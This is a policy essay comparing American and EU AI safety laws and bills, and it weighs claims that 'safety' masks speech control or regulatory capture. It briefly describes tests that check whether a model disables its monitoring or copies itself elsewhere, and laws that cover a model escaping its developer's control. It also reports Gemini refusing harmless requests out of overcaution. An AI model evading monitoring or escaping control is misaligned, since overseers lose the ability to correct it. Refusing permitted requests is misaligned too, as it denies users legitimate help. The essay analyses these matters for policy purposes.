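California's legislature has passed two bills meant to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms," meaning mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

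Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he considered it too narrow. He objected that it sorted models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not let the state block a model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must send the state summaries of their risk assessments. All developers of frontier models must publish a report on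 each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is the main limit on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Risk from information that people can already find elsewhere doesn't count. The definition doesn't cover an offensive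 joke or a false claim about an election.

SB 53 regulates one kind of speech. It requires developers to publish documents they might prefer to keep private and prohibits them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Securities law puts similar duties on companies that sell shares.

The law also has one wider social aim. It set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cloud. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* gives the cloud's purpose as "to expand safe and equitable AI research". Equity is a goal for the cloud and places no duty on AI developers.

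Newsom's publicity for SB 53 was less precise than the law's text. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to "enhance online safety", a phrase that usually means protecting internet users from abuse and harmful content. SB 53 doesn't address those problems, so someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have expected a content moderation law.

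New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of bill but ended up close to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

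The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. As JD Supra explains, it also covered distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities) if that cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can enforce parts of it too.

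Most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* singles out the RAISE Act because it deals with catastrophic harm instead. So state legislators have mostly used the word "safety" for narrow bills about catastrophic harm, and those who want to regulate biased algorithms tend to say so.

### Europe and Texas

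The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the texts. Its first article says the act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including ones that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and providers of these systems must check their training data for bias. It also requires companies to label deepfakes.

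CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" to deal with generative models like ChatGPT. Under the resulting chapter, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All providers of general-purpose models, except those that release certain models openly, must also record how much energy their models consume.

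The act defines "systemic risk" to include serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, so the term covers more than the catastrophes it suggests. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, narrows this somewhat. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories must always assess. Three also appear in the American texts: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people through persuasion or deception. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

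Harmful manipulation is the item in the safety chapter that comes closest to regulating speech, because persuasion is usually lawful. The drafters limited it to strategic, large-scale efforts, but a company still has to judge when persuasion becomes harmful. Elon Musk's xAI, though hostile to content moderation, signed the safety chapter in 2025 while refusing the chapters on transparency and copyright.

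The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA, began with wider aims that its drafters later dropped. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, released the first draft in October 2024. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people's lives, such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies that built or used such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and write assessments of each system's effects.

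The Senate Commerce Committee announced that its chairman, Senator Cruz, was investigating the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that it called a key player in the creation of this draft bill. In the announcement, the committee objected to the draft's "so-called 'safety' standards", which it linked to "Biden-era censorship around race and gender", and to a requirement for testing and approval before anyone could use an AI system.

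The committee was right that the draft regulated discrimination and would have put new costs on AI developers. The charge of censorship fits the draft poorly, because its main duties concerned decisions about jobs and loans and left people free to say what they liked about race and gender. Companies would also have carried out the assessments themselves, which falls well short of needing official approval. The word "safety" isn't in the title, and it was the bill's critics who applied that label and then objected to it.

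The version that Texas enacted in June 2025, in force since January 2026, drops the duties of care and the compulsory assessments for private companies. Instead, it forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime, producing sexual images of children, or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. An unequal outcome alone does not prove that a company intended to discriminate. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't correct.

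As enacted, TRAIGA comes closer than SB 53 or the RAISE Act to regulating what a chatbot may say, because it restricts encouraging self-harm, which can be lawful speech in some circumstances. That restriction is narrow because it requires intent. The final text still covers some discrimination, though much less than the draft did.

### The bills before Congress

No federal law yet regulates frontier AI in the name of safety. The current proposals are partly based on the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that members of Congress released in June 2026. ArcaMax reported that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. But the draft also covered workforce training, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's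 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI.

Seven weeks later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took out the part about frontier models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The July bill concerns catastrophic risk and contains few wider social aims, while the June draft had several.

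The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

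Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves the testing to independent organisations.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This is in effect a licence, and Hashim and colleagues think it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 3 December as part of what his office called a "Major AI Safety Package" (press release, Targeted News Service).

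The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further than either. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

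The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) justifies the SAFE AI Act by citing threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. It mentions civil penalties and describes the bill as a floor on which states can build. One provision may cover more than catastrophes, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An AI agent's break-in to a single company's server would be such an action, and traditional safety engineers would class it as harm to property.

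### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It is the narrowest of the federal proposals. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the bill's language resembles SB 53's.

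Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, complained that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

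Anthropic's draft would override state laws that govern frontier AI, except child safety laws. It would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* concluded that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law, though he considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research good. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise at least part of the draft.

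### How the texts compare

The last column of the table shows whether a text affects lawful speech, bias or climate. For the three bills before Congress, the column is based on their main provisions.

| Text and status | Harms covered | Thresholds | Main duties | Enforcement | Speech, bias or climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4 (revoked January 2025) | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department | Bias, in the definition of red-teaming; other sections cover civil rights and climate |
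| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Attorney general, with fines tied to training costs | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish frameworks and reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general, up to $1 million | Developers' statements about risk; equity as an aim of CalCompute |
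| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Catastrophic harm, much as in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Publish frameworks, report incidents | New state office and attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developers' statements about risk |
| EU AI Act (applies in stages) | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | Bans, checks on high-risk systems, evaluation of the largest models | National authorities and the Commission; up to 3% of turnover for general-purpose models | All three |
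| EU code, safety chapter (voluntary) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, other systemic risks | As in the act | Framework, evaluations, incident reports | The Commission, through the act | Speech, through manipulation; bias, through fundamental rights |
| TRAIGA, first draft (not enacted) | Mainly algorithmic discrimination | None by computing power | Reasonable care, impact assessments | Attorney general | Bias |
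| TRAIGA, enacted (in force) | Intended harms such as self-harm, crime and discrimination | None by computing power | Avoid the forbidden purposes | Attorney general, up to $200,000 | Intended bias; some speech about self-harm |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (proposed) | Catastrophic risk | Duties vary with developer size | Independent evaluation, incident reports | Commerce Department can block models | No |
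| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Dangers from advanced models | Advanced models | Government approval before release | Commerce Department can refuse approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and security | Frontier models | Government testing, safety standards, limits on capability growth | Civil penalties, liability, blocking orders | No |
| Anthropic's bill (leaked draft) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, for blocking a model | Periodic independent evaluation | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | No |

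SB 1047, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the duties SB 53 places on developers address only catastrophic risk. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft also target catastrophic risk, though neither seems to tie every power to a threshold in deaths or dollars. Biden's order, the EU AI Act and the Great American AI Act combine catastrophic risk with wider social aims, and TRAIGA's first draft was almost entirely about one such aim.

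Judged by their text, the American state laws are the worst fit for the claim that "safety" laws are really about something else. Biden's order fits it better, but its wider aims were stated openly. The claim is harder to judge for laws that let officials define "safe" later. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write the standards that models must meet, and a future administration could try to stretch them to cover bias or political content. Its success would depend on how tightly the act's final text tied those standards to particular harms.

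Legislators can reduce that danger by fixing the list of harms in the statute, as California did and as Anthropic proposes. Hashim criticizes this rigidity in Anthropic's draft because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. The same rigidity would prevent an official from adding disinformation to the list.

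## Is "safety" a pretext for controlling speech?

A statute that lists the harms it covers limits what an official can order. But critics who think "safety" is a cover for controlling speech say that officials who wanted posts taken off social media usually complained to the companies, which then changed their rules, rather than giving orders. If officials did the same with AI, the careful wording of a law like SB 53 would offer little protection.

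Critics cite the pandemic as a precedent. Republican staff in the House concluded that the Biden White House spent months pressing Facebook, Google and Amazon to remove books, videos and posts. Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response by the end of 2021, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, later told the committee that officials had repeatedly pressured his staff over Covid posts and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

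Senator Cruz called this "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" in his September 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. He took the phrase from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. The majority did not decide whether the government had censored anyone, because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

Officials and companies often described this work as protection. The companies' moderators worked in "trust and safety" departments, and Cruz recalls that Biden's climate adviser, Gina McCarthy, called disagreeable remarks about climate change "a threat to public health". Cruz thinks AI policy repeats the campaign. He says the government missed its chance to regulate social media in its infancy and saw AI as a new opportunity to step in early.

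AI could also give a censor more power than social media did. Social media moderators act after somebody has written a post, and the author often finds out. A chatbot's developer can shape answers before the model writes them. After the model has learned from a huge body of text, the developer scores its answers and trains it to favor those that follow written guidelines. A guideline on hateful or misleading answers can change what the model tells everyone who asks, and users never see what it would have said without the guideline.

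The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* applies this argument to Anthropic, which trains its models on a written "constitution" and wants them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The article's objection is "Harmless to whom?", and it calls the word "safety" a "smokescreen for political censorship". The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway thinks the people raising the alarm are planning for the years after Trump. She said they wanted to be able to "engage in ongoing censorship and control", as LaChance (2026) reported in *Mollie Hemingway*.

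### From social media to AI

Cruz told RAND that the people and organisations shaping AI rules were "the very same ones" that had helped censor social media. His main example was RAND itself, whose staff supplied draft text for the safety section of Biden's executive order. The Department of Homeland Security had hired RAND in 2021 and 2022 to study false and misleading information. In 2023 RAND researchers suggested that the government track such information in the virtual worlds known as the metaverse.

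Cruz's best evidence is a RAND paper on generative AI from April 2024. It suggested that the government consider setting "requirements for basic content moderation regimes", perhaps through rules about training data or filters on what users type and what models answer. As an alternative, it suggested that lawmakers could make AI developers liable for their content. RAND had helped to write the president's AI policy, and it was also publishing ideas for regulating what AI systems say.

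This is weaker evidence about the order itself. The paper appeared six months later, and the order's safety section contains no such moderation requirement. RAND is a large research organisation, and Cruz named nobody there who had worked on both the order and social media. He mentioned watchdog groups' concerns that federal research awards had led to censorship of conservatives and Christians, but did not link RAND's contracts to the removal of any post.

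House Republicans made a related complaint. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming summarises two reports by a subcommittee on which she served. The first, published in February 2024, accused the National Science Foundation of giving universities and nonprofits multi-million-dollar grants to build AI tools for censoring speech "at scale". The subtitle of the second, *Censorship's Next Frontier* (December 2024), accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech.

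The two reports describe different dangers. An agency could pay for software that finds forbidden posts without regulating any AI model, or test models for knowledge of bioweapons without paying for such software. The grants are a reason to watch what the government does with AI, but to show that safety rules serve the same purpose, critics need evidence about the rules or the people who wrote them.

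*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an article by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against internet censorship, describes some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from work against disinformation. One of them is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Donald Trump or simply restoring his account. Facebook could, for example, delay his posts by seven days or have experts review them. Ovadya also suggested "literacy friction", in which people who wanted to read a post that broke the rules might first have to watch instructional material and answer questions about it.

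In May 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising on applications to its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The programme offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Its suggested questions included how an assistant should treat public figures and disputed viewpoints. Ovadya had therefore moved from one field to the other, and his new work concerned speech. But he was advising a private company on grants, and the programme's stated purpose was to give the public more say over such rules.

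The Foundation for Freedom Online is less convincing on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities. It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Those facts might reflect the political views of METR's staff, but to support its charge about controlling speech, the foundation would have to show that METR marks models down for the opinions in their output.

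### Google's Gemini images

The critics' best-known example involved a company's product rather than a government rule. In February 2024, users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of historical figures and got Black founding fathers, female popes and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. It also admitted that Gemini had become overcautious and refused harmless requests.

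Image generators have tended to show too few women and members of racial minorities when users ask for doctors, judges or chief executives. Google tried to correct this inaccuracy but introduced a more conspicuous one.

The Gemini incident supports the claim that whoever defines an acceptable model shapes what it tells people. Users noticed the distortion in its images of George Washington because they knew roughly what he looked like. They might not have noticed a similar distortion in an answer about crime statistics.

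The episode is much weaker evidence about regulation. No American law required Google to tune its images that way, and the problem had nothing to do with AI safety in the narrow sense. Google may have been anticipating what regulators wanted, but showing that would take evidence from inside the company.

### Cruz's definition of "safety"

Cruz made the charge about speech most directly in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also released. He claimed that certain experts who warn about AI safety "define" the risks as disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and "risks to the environment". He said people who spread such "hyperbole" want to "gain control over information flow". If he were right about how the risks are defined, a safety agency would spend much of its time judging what people say and what machines generate.

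His first source for the definition is the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which came out of the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with advisers from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Its table of contents lists 13 risks in three groups, and each of Cruz's three phrases matches a heading in a different group.

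| Group | Heading Cruz quotes | Headings he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Harm to individuals through fake content; cyber offence; dual-use science |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Product functionality issues; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; privacy; copyright |

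Cruz quotes the headings correctly, but his selection changes their meaning. He omits cyberattacks, dual-use science (research that might help someone make a weapon) and loss of control, which is the next heading after bias. Going by the page numbers, his three risks take up about five of the 22 pages on individual risks, while these three omissions take up about six.

Cruz is right that the report covers more than catastrophes. Bengio wrote in a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that it "takes a broad view on AI safety" and ranges from bias and disinformation to national security and loss of control. Cruz could accurately have written that leading experts count disinformation among AI's safety risks. By using the word "define", he instead presents three items from a list of 13 as the whole meaning of "safety".

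Cruz concluded that these people want enforceable global standards that would let officials censor AI-generated material. Bengio favours regulation, but as he notes in the post, the report makes no policy recommendations, because the governments behind it did not ask for any.

The letter treats the European Union's AI Act the same way. Cruz quotes a passage about harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The passage is from recital 110, a part of the act's preamble that explains systemic risk. The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety, none of which Cruz mentions. Still, a defender of free speech has reason to dislike "false" content as a category of risk.

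Cruz warned that the "radical left" might import Europe's censorship powers. But the British government that hosted the summit was Conservative, and it also talked about AI risk in broad terms. The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) records that Rishi Sunak and Harris discussed the risks of frontier AI, "including issues like bias and disinformation". This makes a plot by the American left less likely, but it may not reassure people who distrust all governments on speech. The report's advisers also included nominees from China and Saudi Arabia, which censor heavily.

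Cruz relies on a post by Elon Musk to explain why politicians use the word "misinformation". Musk wrote that politicians who say they want to stop misinformation really want to stop people contradicting their lies. Cruz introduces the post with "As we now know", but it is only Musk's opinion.

Later editions of the report may give critics less to quote. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those linked to the most capable systems.

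### What Harris said at Bletchley

In the RAND letter, Cruz also quotes Harris as saying at the AI safety summit that "one of the greatest threats to democracy is mis- and disinformation". He shortened her sentence without distorting it. The transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023), shows that she was answering a reporter's question about how AI-generated disinformation might affect the coming American and British elections.

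Cruz leaves out the example Harris gave. She said the Senate Intelligence Committee, on which she served, had investigated Russia's interference in the 2016 election and documented the attempt. A Republican chaired that committee. Cruz uses her words as evidence of a plan to silence Americans, but her example was about a foreign government deceiving American voters.

Harris did not propose removing anybody's posts. In London the day before, the measure she had mentioned was new tools from technology companies that would label audio and pictures, without removing them, to help consumers tell whether they were AI-generated.

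But some of what she said at Bletchley helps the critics. Asked whether anything could be done before the election, she replied, "We're going to do everything we can", but didn't say what that might include or where it would stop. She also said that civil society groups had an important voice in "defining safety, defining risk, and defining who is vulnerable". To critics who already suspected that activists would decide what counts as safe, this came close to confirming it.

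### What NIST's guidance asks

Cruz had a stronger case against the generative AI profile that NIST wrote under Biden's order. He told Garland that the profile helps developers reduce "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content", quoting a Commerce Department press release. The profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), does cover such content. One of its 12 risks includes "difficulty controlling public exposure to hateful and disparaging or stereotyping content", and much of that speech is legal in the United States.

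NIST also matches each risk to the qualities of trustworthy AI that it threatens. It lists "safe" among the qualities for hateful content, environmental impacts and "information integrity", its heading for disinformation. For harmful bias it lists fairness and reliability instead. So NIST connected two of Cruz's three items with safety. False information does not obviously fit NIST's earlier definition of a safe system, which concerns life, health, property and the environment. NIST's example of an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market, comes close to fitting it.

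The profile's first risk is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Cruz does not mention. But the profile excludes "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It has a section on stereotypes, but its 12 risks do not include loss of control, which a reader might expect a federal document on AI safety to cover.

The profile is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counts more than 200 suggested actions in it. NIST says these mostly concern governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and provenance (tracking where content came from).

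Cruz went further in the RAND letter, writing that companies had to report to the government how well their models conformed to "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards". The order did make companies report test results, but it tied those reports to separate NIST guidance on red-teaming. The draft Cruz cites under that clause is called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. His fear had some basis, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs, but he described a possible future use of the reports as if it were a requirement.

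Cruz also compared NIST's concerns to those the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had used to justify censorship during the 2020 election and the pandemic. A Senate Commerce Committee report on CISA warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning from social media to AI. The 2020 election took place under President Trump, so at least some of the conduct Cruz objects to predates the Biden administration.

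### Testing for weapons and testing for opinions

People who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense reply that their work does not govern opinions. Testers give a model laboratory problems and judge whether its answers would help a novice make a pathogen. They look for signs of loss of control by giving the model a simulated job and checking whether it disables its monitoring or copies itself elsewhere. Neither result depends on what the model tells users about abortion or voter ID.

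This is a good reply to the charge as Cruz states it, and his own letter gives an example. He wrote to Garland because of a San Francisco conference, co-hosted by the British AI Safety Institute, on "the future of AI model safety evaluations" and "risk thresholds". The conference was about the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which deal with dangerous capabilities.

Safety is harder to separate from control of speech when the risk is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risks, published in December 2023, included persuasion among its tracked categories, but the company dropped that category in 2025. The European code of practice still includes "harmful manipulation". Testers can measure how far a model shifts people's beliefs without deciding which beliefs are true, but it is harder to stay neutral when deciding which uses of a persuasive model to block.

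A developer can use the same training methods to teach a model to refuse requests for help making nerve gas or requests for jokes about a politician. This gives critics a reason to want developers to publish their rules for what models refuse, but it does not show that people worried about nerve gas want to restrict political humor.

The Dossier concedes that some people in the field sincerely want protection from runaway superintelligence. It argues that they still help the censors, because calls to stop all AI development make content rules look moderate. If so, the relationship is strained. Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, resents the use of "safety" for work on bias.

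### The "woke AI" order

The Trump administration has since set conditions on what the AI models the government buys can say. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

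Federal contracts must include these terms. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. NIST's profile had no comparable penalty.

The order's reasoning resembles Harris's, which Cruz attacked. Harris had asked whether a flood of disinformation was not existential for democracy, and the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its examples include Gemini's images of the founding fathers, though it does not name Google, and a model that refused to approve of misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The Dossier also recommends the misgendering test to its readers.

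It also takes sides while calling for neutrality. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, which almost anyone would want a model to avoid, but also "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", concepts that scholars debate. A developer who concluded that the evidence supported one of these concepts could have trouble satisfying both principles at once.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection for Americans from "biased AI outputs". The order's defenders can point out that the government is acting as a customer and may choose what it buys. They can also point out that the order says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how private models work, lets vendors meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models, and allows exceptions for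 national security systems.

A large customer can still influence a product that everyone else uses. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called neutrality in AI models "really just unworkable". He expected AI companies to end up "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". The American Bazaar, which reported his comments, also reported that some people who thought Biden had gone too far in promoting DEI worried about the precedent Trump was setting.

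The word "safety" does not appear in the order. An administration that wants to influence what chatbots say can do it in the name of truth, so giving up the word would not remove the temptation to control speech. The order supports the critics' general point that the power to define an acceptable model is a power over speech, but it undermines the narrower claim that only progressives, or people who talk about safety, want to use that power.

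### Pressure without orders

The evidence does not show that people who warn about bioweapons or loss of control over AI secretly want to control speech. Cruz's main evidence depends on omitting those dangers from his account of a report that discusses them at length. The officials who wanted action on disinformation said so publicly, so "pretext" is the wrong word for them too. Critics can still object to that aim, and to calling it "safety", without proving that anyone hid it.

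The worry about informal pressure is more convincing, because it applies even if the regulation began in good faith. An AI company that needs an agency's permission to release a model has a strong reason to accommodate the agency's other wishes, including ones outside the statute. SB 53 gives California little such leverage because the state cannot block a model, while the MONITOR Act would give the federal government a great deal. The Dossier imagines a President Newsom using this influence to suppress doubts about climate policy, and a progressive could as easily imagine a Republican president using it to suppress talk of systemic racism.

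Congress could reduce this risk without weakening tests for dangerous capabilities, for example by forbidding evaluators to consider a model's political viewpoint. The Senate Commerce Committee report on CISA recommends a law to make federal agencies' communications with private companies more transparent. If such a law covered an AI regulator, outsiders could see whether officials who asked a company about pathogens also asked about politics.

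## Is "safety" a pretext for shielding large AI companies from competition?

An agency that can block AI models has leverage over the companies that make them, so those companies have a strong reason to seek influence over the agency. Critics who worry about such influence, known as regulatory capture, say large developers exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will pass rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

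### How capture works

The charge rests on a theory that George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out in his 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new competitors, and had not let a new major airline into the American market since the board's creation in 1938. Butter producers wanted the state to restrict margarine, a substitute for their product.

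Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each loses so little. A traveller who overpays by a few dollars has no reason to study airline policy, while the airlines have millions at stake and can hire people to study it full time.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the federal government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why rules that limit competition often come with a moral argument. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, profit because legal shops must close. A politician can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. Yandle thought the rules that lasted were those with both kinds of supporter.

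The Baptists in this story are sincere, and they need not know that the bootleggers exist. You also can't judge whether Sunday drinking does harm from the fact that a bootlegger supports a rule against it.

### A fixed cost of $2 million

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in audits, lawyers and reports. A firm with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.02%.

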